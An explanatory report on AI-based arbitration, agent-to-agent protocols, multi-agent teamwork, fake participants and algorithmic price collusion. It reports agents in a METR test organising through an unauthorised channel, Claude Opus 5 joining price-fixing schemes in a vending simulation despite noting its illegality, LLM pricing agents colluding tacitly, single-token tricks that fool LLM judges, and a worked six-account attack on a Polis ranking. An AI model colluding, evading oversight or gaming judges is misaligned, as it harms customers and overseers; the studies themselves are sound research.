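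3. *Weighing the case.* It considers how the dispute looks from legal precedent, ordinary morality and each party's position, and simulates a debate where these conflict.
4. *Giving a reasoned ruling.* It explains the decision and, where useful, which facts would have changed it.
5. *Paying automatically.* A neutral account that has held the 400 since the start releases it according to the ruling. A party that submitted evidence very likely to be fraudulent pays a small penalty.
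6. *Hearing appeals.* A small fee buys a deeper automated review, a larger one brings in human auditors, and the courts come last.

Forethought thinks language models can already do basic versions of the first four steps. It is unclear how to handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events, such as two photographs of the same wall. Disputes about purely digital work are an easier place to start.

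### The services on offer

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers arbitrations, runs the best-known AI arbitration service. In November 2025 it opened an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing, and it has since added commercial cases. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the AAA trained the model on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards. Both parties must opt in. They exchange written submissions in cycles of ten business days and correct the model's summaries of their own claims and evidence. The model then analyses the issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues.

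According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the model's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. They therefore can't tell whether the human arbitrator weighed the case independently or just approved the model's draft. The association could help by publishing how often its arbitrators change the draft's outcome.

The service advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, repeated these figures in May but noted that the service had not issued its first award as of March, so they are very unlikely to be based on many finished cases. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the association promises a larger cut in time, from 60–75 days to 30–45.

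The AAA's AI arbitrator has had a slow start, partly because both sides must consent to using it. In *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, Simson (2026) found that lawyers were enthusiastic about the tool but reluctant to be the first to use it. The AAA now also offers a simulator that gives a non-binding prediction of the outcome based on one party's submission.

Smaller claims may suit the technology better, because people who bring them often have no other remedy. In August 2026 the Canadian firm ADR Chambers (2026) launched aiADR, a service in which an AI system decides small disputes for a fixed fee in under two months. A human arbitrator checks the reasoning before the award is issued.

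Kleros, a blockchain-based service that opened in 2018, settles disputes with jurors drawn at random from people who have deposited its token. Jurors who vote with the majority share the deposits that the others lose. Kleros has decided well over a thousand disputes, many of them about whether an entry belongs on a public list. Each appeal roughly doubles the jury, typically from three to seven and then fifteen. If each juror is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a jury of three reaches the right result 90 per cent of the time and a jury of seven 97 per cent. But the payments reward jurors for guessing how the others will vote, so a common misreading of the evidence can win.

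A losing party has few ways to undo a bad arbitration award. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* explains that arbitrators can usually correct only clerical or computational errors after issuing an award, and a party who thinks AI distorted the decision on the merits has to ask a court to set the award aside. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant alleged that his arbitrator had outsourced the decision to ChatGPT. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the allegation.

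### How well language models judge

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent favoured him. Sympathy had swayed the judges more than precedent had, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. In a follow-up about which state's law applied to a car accident, GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, and judges did so about half the time. Both sides in an invoice dispute probably want this strictness, but it is less attractive when a rule produces an obviously unfair result. These cases also had tidy, undisputed facts, unlike most real disputes.

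AI models are weaker on consistency. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025) asked three leading models of the time 500 hard questions from real court cases, repeating each question word for word. All three sometimes gave different answers about who should win, even at the setting that should make their answers least random. Newer models may be more consistent, but an arbitration service can check by running every case ten times. If the results split six to four, the case is close and should go to a person.

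Parties will also try to manipulate the judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models which grade answers against a known solution could be tricked into accepting a response with no answer in it, such as a single colon or a phrase like "Thought process:". A litigant has far more opportunity to manipulate a model, because they supply half of what it reads. The human reviewer protects against this only if they read the original documents, since a summary by the same model may reflect the manipulation.

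Forethought suggests running an AI arbitrator alongside ordinary proceedings, giving it the same evidence but no power over the result. An organisation with a few hundred closed disputes can run this test on them at little cost. It should also submit each case a second time with the parties' names and the order of their submissions swapped, and count how many rulings change.

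## Getting many AI agents to work together

Suppose a publisher's AI agent hires five translation agents, run by different companies, to translate a safety manual into five languages. The agents have to find one another, prove whom they act for, read each other's messages, and pay or be paid. If the Polish translation is unusable, the publisher also needs a record of what the agents agreed and someone who is liable to compensate it. Within one company, an engineer can arrange all this by hand, but agents from different companies need common standards.

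| What the agents need | What exists in late 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| To find one another | Agent2Agent "agent cards", Agent Name Service | Whether an agent is any good |
| Proof of whom an agent acts for | Agent Name Service | What the agent may do on that party's behalf |
| A common message format | Model Context Protocol for tools, Agent2Agent for other agents | Whether both sides mean the same thing by "finished" |
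| Payment | Agent Payments Protocol and several rivals | Whether the work was worth paying for |
| A record | Public logs of registrations, competing formats for signed receipts | What agents tell one another elsewhere |
| Someone liable | PACT, one person's draft | Losses above an agreed cap, and enforcement in court |

### The protocols and who runs them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives AI applications a standard way to use outside tools and data. With it, a translation agent can look up terms in a glossary without custom code. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which followed in April 2025, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and how to contact it, so a publisher's agent can read the cards of five translation agents and send each one a task.

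MCP is very widely used. ITmedia's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート*, a Japanese news report from September 2026, puts downloads of MCP's main software kits at nearly 500 million a month. Growth in use is more informative, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. In August, ChatGPT users' tool calls through MCP were 98 times their January level. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) cites more than 150 organisations supporting A2A and built-in support from the big cloud providers. That shows how many companies endorse the standard, but not how often agents from different companies give each other tasks.

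Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported A2A's move there in August. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 members by October, including the US standards agency NIST. Shared ownership makes it harder for one company to tailor a standard to its own products, but it doesn't let anyone control how others use it. *Ungovernable By Definition* points out that adopters need no licence or certificate. In September, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba all launched agent platforms that use MCP. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* lists weak credentials, software vulnerabilities and incompatible implementations among the remaining risks.

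Agent Name Service (ANS) ties an agent's identity to a web domain. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* explains that an operator first proves it controls a domain, then receives certificates for its agent, and the registration is recorded in a public log. A system that gets a request can check that the agent has a registration that hasn't been revoked and holds the matching key. The publisher can therefore check which domain a translator belongs to, but a fraudster can own a domain too. Eleven organisations take part in ANS. People from the domain seller GoDaddy hold three of the five seats on its first steering committee, but after an election due within a year, no company may hold half or more of the seats.

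In September 2025, Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI agents pay for things on a customer's behalf. The customer signs a "mandate" that states what the agent may buy and on what terms, and the seller can check the signature. Rivals include the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, and x402 from Coinbase, which lets software pay for a single request in digital currency.

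Record-keeping is the least settled of these needs. Even a complete log of official messages may not be enough. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents being tested the previous month had organised themselves through an unauthorised channel.

### Who pays when the work is bad

None of these standards covers what the translator owes the publisher for a useless manual. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a contract format that does. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. One independent author wrote it, the IETF has not endorsed it, and it will expire on 8 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

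Sharma's worked contract has a price of 180 digital dollars:

1. The buyer and seller sign the contract, which includes a fingerprint of the acceptance test, so neither can change the test later.
2. The buyer locks the 180 with a neutral service, the facilitator. The seller deposits a bond of 18, and a separate 0.50 pays for checking.
3. The seller delivers the work with evidence. A delivery without the required evidence counts as a failure.
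4. A verifier, who can't also be the facilitator, runs the agreed test. If the work passes, the facilitator pays the seller.
5. For the next hour, anyone can submit proof of fraud. After that, and once any subcontracts are final, the seller gets the bond back.

If the work fails the test, the facilitator still holds the buyer's 180. But if somebody proves fraud after the payment, the facilitator holds only 18 of the seller's money, so the buyer depends heavily on a good test. Good tests are hard to write. Sharma notes that if a test requires a certain percentage of the returned rows to be correct, a seller can pass it by returning one correct row out of millions. PACT therefore also requires a check that the work is complete.

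The bond has to be larger when checks are rare. If the buyer pays on delivery and checks one job in ten, only a bond above $150 deters a seller who could save $15 by faking the work. Few small sellers could afford to lock up that much for a $180 job.

PACT also covers subcontractors. If the Polish translator hires another agent, the translator is still responsible to the publisher and has its own claim against the agent it hired. The draft doesn't replace the courts or cover knock-on losses above the cap, such as the cost of reprinting the manual. Sharma calls it an experiment that will succeed if two independently built facilitators can settle contracts between different companies' software. Until then, the publisher's best protection is an ordinary contract with the companies that run the agents.

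### Four ways to divide a job

Once the agents can talk and pay, something has to determine who does what. Most designs use one of these arrangements or a mixture of them:

- *Central planner*: one agent splits the job, hands out the parts and puts the results together.
- *Peers*: agents talk directly to one another until they settle on a plan or an answer.
- *Bidding*: one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the best bid wins. The computer scientist Reid Smith described this in 1980 as the contract net protocol.
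- *Shared board*: agents read and write in a common workspace and pick up whatever needs doing.

With a central planner, the publisher's agent sends five assignments and receives five translations, for a total of 10 messages. With bidding, it announces each of the five languages to all five translators (25 messages), receives a bid from every translator for every language (25), sends five awards and receives five translations, for a total of 60. If the agent announces all five languages in one message to each translator, and each translator replies with one list of bids, the total falls to 20.

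The planner still uses fewer messages, but it may not know that the Polish translator is busy until Monday. If the translator refuses, reassigning the work adds only two messages, but if the translator accepts and delivers late, the publisher misses its deadline. Bidding is worth the extra messages when the agents know more about their price and availability than the planner does. The publisher also has to be able to trust the bids, and a language model may overestimate its ability in Polish.

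The number of messages among peers grows faster than the group, as does the number of conversations between pairs of people. If every translator reports to all the others after each round of work, five translators send 20 messages per round. Twenty translators send 380, compared with 40 messages if they work through a planner. But the planner has to read everything, and the whole job stops if the planner fails.

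A shared board avoids most of this traffic. If one translator asks what an ambiguous warning means, the answer on the board helps the other four. In *ABCoord* (Karaboga and Uluırmak, 2026), agents without a manager or messages improved a shared store of computer programs. Each agent picked a program, saw which tests it failed and made a small change, which the system kept if more tests passed. The agents solved 122 of 232 programming problems, compared with 120 for independent attempts with the same model. Those runs used tests that the model had written. With the official tests, the figures were 160 and 151. Better tests evidently helped much more than sharing did.

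*RoboTeam* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counted messages on longer jobs. Its AI agents controlled 4 to 16 simulated robot arms that carried parts or built pictures from cubes, and the simulation kept running while the agents thought. The median job took 471 messages when a controller directed one worker per arm, 421 when the workers coordinated as peers, and 184 when a single agent created helpers only as needed.

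These arrangements and a single agent working alone all completed between 27 and 29 of the 36 jobs. Each arrangement attempted each job only once, so a difference of one or two jobs could be chance. Teams mainly saved time. In the median job, they were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as the single agent. With the largest sets of arms, a job took the single agent 22 hours and the controller and its workers five and a half. The teams also used more tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes and that providers charge for.

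### When more agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, giving each team roughly the same total number of steps as the single agent. On financial research, teams with a central planner scored 0.63 on average, compared with 0.35 for a single agent, because the planner's helpers could search company filings and news at the same time.

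On a planning task in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The single agent scored 0.57, a team with a planner scored 0.28, and agents that worked separately scored 0.17, a drop of 70 per cent from the single agent's score. A single agent could make a wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful.

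Kim and colleagues also estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold when a planner checked their work. These figures estimate how much extra computing resulted from coordination failures. Overall, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

They found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. A simple model from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives one possible reason. Suppose 30 per cent of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one in each round of discussion, and 10 per cent of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. A group that starts with half its agents right has 60 per cent right after one round, but a group that starts with 90 per cent right falls to 84 per cent, because it has many more right answers to lose. With more rounds, both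 groups move towards 75 per cent.

Many apparent gains from teamwork come from the extra computing. Five agents make at least five attempts at a problem, so a fair comparison gives a single agent five attempts too and takes its most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt. In 53 of them, the team did no better than a single agent given repeated attempts. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67 per cent of the time on average and a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, but a vote over five separate attempts was right 74.7 per cent of the time and used less computing than the debate.

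Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose reporting "collaboration gain", the team's score divided by the best score a single agent can get with the same resources. Only a value above 1 shows a benefit from working together, and in the debate example it is at most 0.96.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that when all the agents see the same information, they can't add to it by talking to one another. Similarly, in the trials of AI facilitators for human groups, the gains were clearest when members held different facts. But different information isn't enough. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, agents that each held part of the evidence for a choice among four options did worse than random guessing.

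Whether to split a job among agents also depends on its length. A single agent may lose track of details as its history grows, while a team loses some information at every handover. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) measured both effects on a bookkeeping task and used the measurements to calculate how long a job must be before splitting it should help.

In the best test so far of specialised agents in customer service, a team of three did worse than a single agent. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The team had a planner that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. On average, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. In the two cases where the single agent was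 weak enough for the 45 per cent rule to predict a benefit from a team, the team's success rate was also lower, by 13 and 22 points.

The team had a serious design flaw. Its planner couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change data were not carried out exactly as written. A better-designed team might have done better, but the trial still shows that the rule is not a safe guide for a new kind of work. Before building a team, an organisation should try the job with one agent on the same budget.

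### When agents want the same thing

Agents with different owners may also compete, for example when electric cars look for a free charger. Johnson (2026) tested a small version of this problem in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to try for a shared resource with room for between one and six of them. They could not talk to each other and did not know the capacity. Each used a language model to predict demand from the number of agents that had tried in recent rounds. If there was room for everyone who tried, each of them gained a point and the other agents each lost one. If too many tried, the scoring was reversed.

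Johnson compared simple, identical agents sharing a limited resource with more sophisticated populations that used different models, learned from their results or formed groups. When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, the sophisticated populations generally overloaded it more often than the simple ones. When it had room for more than about 60 per cent, the most sophisticated populations almost never overloaded it. Johnson concludes that a city with seven cars and two chargers should give the cars identical, cheap software, but that with five chargers it should invest in diverse models that learn.

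This advice needs some caution. The designer of the simple agents had in effect given them the right answer, by having each try at random with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With room for one, each of the seven agents tries one time in seven, and they overload the resource in about 26 per cent of rounds, compared with 91.5 per cent for the most sophisticated population. With room for five, the simple agents overload it 36 per cent of the time. The group-forming agents avoided this, but partly because only three or four usually tried, which left places empty.

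Johnson also reports that in the scarcest case some agents won 84.2 per cent of the time while the system was failing. The resource was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, so most of these wins must have been points for staying away, which in a real car park would mean the driver went home without charging.

The models were also tiny, with 124 to 410 million parameters, although Johnson cites a follow-up in which much larger commercial models did worse. The experiment is most relevant to devices that can't communicate. If they can, a booking system that gives each charger to one car at a time prevents overload and leaves no charger idle, regardless of how capable the AI in the cars is.

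### People in the team

When people work alongside agents, checking the agents' output can become the bottleneck. If five agents each produce four drafts a day and a careful review takes half an hour, one person would need ten hours a day to review them all.

Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, observed something similar among twelve researchers at Microsoft. Three teams had 100 minutes each to produce a research paper with AI tools. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one result and changed five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. The teams may have made some of those decisions privately, or the observers may have missed them. But two of the three teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". Combining the results was hard because each person had worked in their own AI session, which the others couldn't see. The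 exercise had no comparison group without AI, and with so little time people might have skipped checks anyway.

A much larger field experiment by Farach and colleagues, which Sankaran and Banerjee summarise, shows that how a team uses AI can matter as much as having it. Some of the 388 participants, all employees of the clothing company Gap, worked in pairs that talked a problem through and then had Microsoft's Copilot draft a document from the transcript. These pairs were much less likely to finish a document, and their documents scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale. It is uncertain how much of this the method caused, because session times and who dropped out also differed.

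Neither study tested a good way to organise the reviewing. Sankaran and Banerjee suggest limiting how much unreviewed work the AI tools can produce, recording who owns each decision, and letting team members see the sources and assumptions behind each other's results. The limit is simple to set up. If reviewers can handle eight drafts a day, for example, the agents stop when eight are waiting.

AI reviewers can reduce the load, but they are not a reliable last check. In Yang and Shi's customer service test, adding a policy adviser did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. Agents can reasonably check one another's drafts, while a named person decides on anything that is hard to undo, such as a payment or a publication. That person also needs the time and knowledge to refuse. The publisher would therefore pay a Polish speaker to read the safety warnings before the manual is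 printed.

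## Guarding against fake participants, collusion and unequal access

Some failures don't show in any single piece of work, so a reviewer who would catch a bad translation can miss them. A consultation may receive thousands of sensible comments that all come from one person's software. Two shops' pricing agents may each choose prices that look reasonable while their customers pay too much.

### Participants who do not exist

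In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants. Such attacks predate chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had sent 7.7 million of them under invented names. Crude campaigns like this often repeat the same text, which makes them easier to detect.

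Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student, sent 1,001 machine-written comments to a consultation on public health insurance in Idaho, more than half of the total. Volunteers who tried to tell them from real comments did no better than guessing. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers online surveys as an invented person with a consistent age, income and outlook. It passed 99.8 per cent of the standard checks for inattentive or automated respondents, at about five cents a survey. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses would have changed who led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The number is small because the race was close, but organisers also hold many votes because opinion is close.

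Fake participants can also change what real ones think. University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some posed as a trauma counsellor or a victim of sexual assault. The forum's users apparently never suggested that the accounts were AI. The team's draft reported that the AI comments persuaded people three to six times as often as human ones, but no journal reviewed that figure, and the team decided not to publish the draft after an outcry in 2025.

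In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that groups of malicious AI agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses "swarm" only for agents that maintain identities, share information, adapt to people's reactions and work towards a common aim with some independence. The components already exist, but nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. An organiser is therefore more likely to encounter one person directing, say, two hundred invented characters, which would not count as a swarm under this definition.

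Bridging limits the power of a large crowd, but an attacker can still manipulate the ranking through the smallest group, which takes the fewest fake accounts to sway. In the earlier Polis example, Y outranked X because only 4 of the 20 people in the smaller group supported X. If an attacker adds six accounts that support X, oppose Y and otherwise vote like the smaller group, the software places them in that group. X's score becomes 59/62 × 11/28, or 0.374, and Y's becomes 43/62 × 15/28, or 0.372, so six accounts out of 86 reverse the ranking.

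### Keeping them out

| Defence | What participants give up | Whom it may exclude | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, with single-use codes sent to chosen addresses | Their address | Everyone not drawn, and people without a fixed address | Invited people who let a chatbot answer |
| Identity check against a document or register | Their name, and perhaps the link between name and views | People without papers, or who distrust the organiser | Stolen and borrowed identities |
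| Proof of personhood, a credential showing that its holder is one real human | A body scan, or an hour at an event | People who refuse or can't get there | Bought and rented credentials |
| Statistical detection of suspicious votes and text | Little beyond their usage records | Honest people whom the software flags by mistake | Fakes that behave differently from one another |

Random selection is the strongest defence against large numbers of fake participants, because an attacker can't volunteer. It works only if the organiser draws names from a register or list of addresses. Camden's panel came from people who had already volunteered online, so any fake volunteers would have been in the draw until somebody phoned or met them. Random selection is also expensive. If 10,000 letters cost £1 each and 4 per cent of people accept, the organiser pays £25 per participant before the discussion starts.

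Identity checks cost less per person where a city already has a register of residents, but they can discourage people from saying what they think. Attaching names to votes had that effect in the student experiment on transgender athletes. The organiser can reduce the problem by having one body check identities and hand out anonymous codes while another collects the answers.

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to confirm that each participant is a different person without using names. The best known is World, formerly Worldcoin, which the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. A device photographs a person's irises, converts the image into a code and checks that nobody has already registered that code. Later, the person's phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that it holds a valid credential. The phone also supplies a number that stays the same within one consultation and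 changes in the next, so an organiser can detect a second entry but two organisers can't match their lists.

The drawback is that people must be scanned to enrol. Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting scans in 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data in 2025. Another proposal, the pseudonym party, has everybody attend events at the same hour and collect one token each. This needs no scan but excludes carers and night workers. Neither method stops people from selling or renting out their credentials. If each credential rents for 10 dollars, the six accounts in the Polis example would cost 60 dollars. Requiring credentials makes an attack more expensive, which may be enough to protect a survey but is not enough for a vote that allocates millions of dollars.

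Statistical detection requires the least from participants, but it mostly catches careless attackers. Suppose any two members of the same opinion group give the same response to each statement 80 per cent of the time, independently across statements. The chance that they match on all of 40 statements is about one in 7,500. But a group of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs, so about 66 pairs would match by luck, and a single matching pair is not evidence of fraud. Thirty identical sets of responses almost certainly come from one author, but an attacker can avoid producing identical sets by adding a little random variation.

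Detectors of machine-written text are unreliable for spotting fake participants, because many real people use a chatbot to tidy their prose. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of English essays by non-native speakers. An organiser can use detection to decide which accounts to contact, but shouldn't remove anyone on that evidence alone. These checks may be enough for an idea-gathering exercise, but a matching pool that rewards a donor for splitting one gift over a hundred accounts needs an identity check or a personhood credential.

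### Pricing agents that stop competing

Real participants can also do harm by coordinating at the expense of people outside the group. The clearest evidence is about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two language model agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make. The paper's demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47, at which neither firm gains by changing its own price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.93. The table gives one firm's profit per round at those prices.

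| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.93 | 33.7 | 11.8 |
| Firm charges 1.47 | 36.8 | 22.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which customers are better off when the firms fail to cooperate. Repetition makes it easier for the firms to cooperate, because a firm that cuts its price gains about 3 once but loses about 11 in every later round if its rival then cuts too. Firms that expect retaliation can keep prices high without ever discussing them.

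The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents couldn't communicate, and nothing told them that the rival was software. Each saw the prices of the last 100 rounds and kept notes for itself. Fish and colleagues ran each of two sets of instructions 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The set that repeated the importance of long-run profit led to higher prices, with profits close to those of a single owner of both businesses. The set that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more led to lower prices. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without thinking about competition.

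To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. This is good evidence that reasoning about avoiding price wars contributes to high prices, but it is probably not the whole cause, because only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the agents' notes mentioned price wars. The original runs used GPT-4, but the result also held with GPT-5.2.

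Real markets are more varied than a pair of identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |
| One patient agent, one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
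| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one older learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the same model | 21% |

Competition with five sellers worked almost as it should. Keppo and colleagues say that mixing in a different type of algorithm "disrupts" collusion. It did make collusion less stable, but customers in that market still paid 8 per cent too much. Using models of different sizes didn't help, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

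How a firm connects the model to its market can matter as much as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that sell identical goods, in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer and most simpler pricing algorithms end up near cost. Agents kept prices high when they chose a price every round and saw the full history, including the rival's prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw only a summary and chose a range of prices every 25 or 50 rounds. When agents with different designs competed, one sometimes set a high price and the other repeatedly sold just below it. So reading a firm's prompts is not enough to judge its pricing agent.

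These results all come from simulations, but field evidence on earlier, simpler software is consistent with them. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where every local competitor had adopted it.

Agents that can communicate may collude openly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulated vending business run by Andon Labs, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-coordination schemes. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could break US law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals, so these cartels were not very stable.

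Collusion is hard to spot from prices alone because outsiders rarely know the competitive price. A seller can check its agent for collusion by running it against a copy of itself in a test market where the competitive price is known. A test with GPT-5-mini by Keppo and colleagues suggests that an explicit instruction to avoid collusion has some effect. The instruction is free to add, but sellers may leave it out because they would lose the extra profit from collusion.

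### What the law reaches

US law prohibits agreements to restrain trade, and courts have had to decide when sharing software amounts to one. Arnold & Porter's *Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that in August 2025 a federal appeals court dismissed a case against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing program. The hotels had not agreed with one another to use it or to follow its advice. In July 2026 another appeals court became the first to let a similar case proceed, this one against Atlantic City hotels, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* attributes the difference largely to the claim that the Atlantic City software pooled the hotels' confidential data. The opinion by McKee (2026) only sends the case back to the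 lower court, so the hotels have not lost.

Pooled data were also central to the government's suit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a judgment that a court approved in May 2026, RealPage must stop using competing landlords' private data to generate recommendations, though it may train its software on data at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and an independent monitor will oversee it for three years. California's new law, in force since January, applies only where firms use a pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coerce others into following its recommendations. It covers algorithms that have two or more users and draw on competitors' data, as Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains.

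In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech, Glad, who leads US criminal antitrust enforcement, considered two competitors that give a language model their confidential data and follow the prices it recommends. He said this could be a criminal agreement if each understood that its data would shape the other's prices. Arnold & Porter noted in June that no such criminal case existed yet.

None of this clearly covers the agents in the experiments, which shared only public prices and whose owners made no agreement. EU law has a similar gap because it also requires an agreement or a "concerted practice". A legislature could close the gap by holding sellers responsible for results, but judges would then need to know what the competitive price would have been.

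### Whether the tools favour defence or abuse

Forethought accepts that the tools it sketches could help AI companies collude against everyone else, or help a small group plot a coup. It also worries that automated deals will displace social ones that reward decent behaviour, leading to more selfishness and crime. It would still build selected versions, because it thinks that the benefits are very large, that the rest of society can use the same tools to resist abuse, and that somebody will otherwise build them with less care. It thinks some of the tools, such as facilitation that everyone can inspect, carry little risk, but it describes the overall balance of benefits and risks as an open question.

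The argument looks weakest on secrecy. Honest firms can already use auditors and courts to check each other's promises, but cartels can't. No court will enforce a cartel's agreement, so members cheat and cartels often collapse. A sealed AI auditor that checks everyone's sales and then deletes the data would give a cartel a way to enforce its agreement. Using AI agents in place of people could also reduce the risk of informers. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of talking, a plot that needs ten people stays secret 60 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for one that needs three people and some AI agents.

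Glad argues the opposite for pricing software, because every query leaves a log and engineers, data scientists and salespeople all know how the product works. His division paid its first whistleblower reward, a million dollars, in January 2026. His argument is persuasive for a commercial service that keeps records, but it doesn't apply to an enclave that discards its key when the job ends.

Yet weak groups need secrecy too. An employee who wants to sign a letter criticising their employer depends on it, while the employer can usually manage without it. The signers need secrecy only until enough people have signed, after which they want everyone to know, whereas a cartel must keep its agreement hidden for as long as it operates. Builders can therefore favour tools that keep individual contributions private but publish the outcome. Where a deal has to stay confidential, they can store sealed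 logs that require a court order to open, though a hostile government could then obtain them too.

The argument that these tools will be built anyway is strongest for facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and matchmaking, which Forethought expects companies to build for profit. It doesn't expect companies to do the same for confidential monitoring, and wants governments and philanthropists to fund it. Those funders therefore can't argue that it would have been built without them, even though it is the tool a cartel would want most. They have to justify it by its benefits, such as checking agreements among AI developers, and by controls over who may use it.

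### Who gets the better tools

Suppose a rule change would move 10 million a year from a million households to ten firms, so that each firm gains a million and each household loses 10. The firms can quickly find one another and afford lawyers, while a household has little reason to spend an evening fighting so small a loss. Forethought points out that in extreme cases, this advantage in organizing produces cartels and oligarchies.

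Cheap coordination tools could narrow the gap. If joining a campaign costs each household 1 instead of an evening, opposing the rule becomes worthwhile, while the firms save a little on lawyers for a deal they would have struck anyway. At 20 per household, only the firms benefit. Cheaper tools also don't remove the households' free-riding problem. Forethought expects tools that need a lot of computing to go to wealthy actors first by default, and expects very large groups and diplomats to be slow to adopt them.

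People with weaker agents may find it difficult to notice their disadvantage. Weaker agents cost some Anthropic employees money without clearly making them less satisfied. The organiser of a marketplace or consultation can detect the disadvantage by recording which model each party used and comparing the results. The simplest remedy is to give everyone the same good agent, but this costs money, may not satisfy a party that prefers its own, and makes everyone dependent on one model.

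### One blind spot in every mediator

Suppose a city's renters and landlords can take disputes to three AI services, all built on the same model, and the model gives too little weight to spoken agreements. A tenant whose landlord promised by phone to make a repair would lose at all three. Human mediators also have prejudices, but not all the same ones, so a second opinion is useful.

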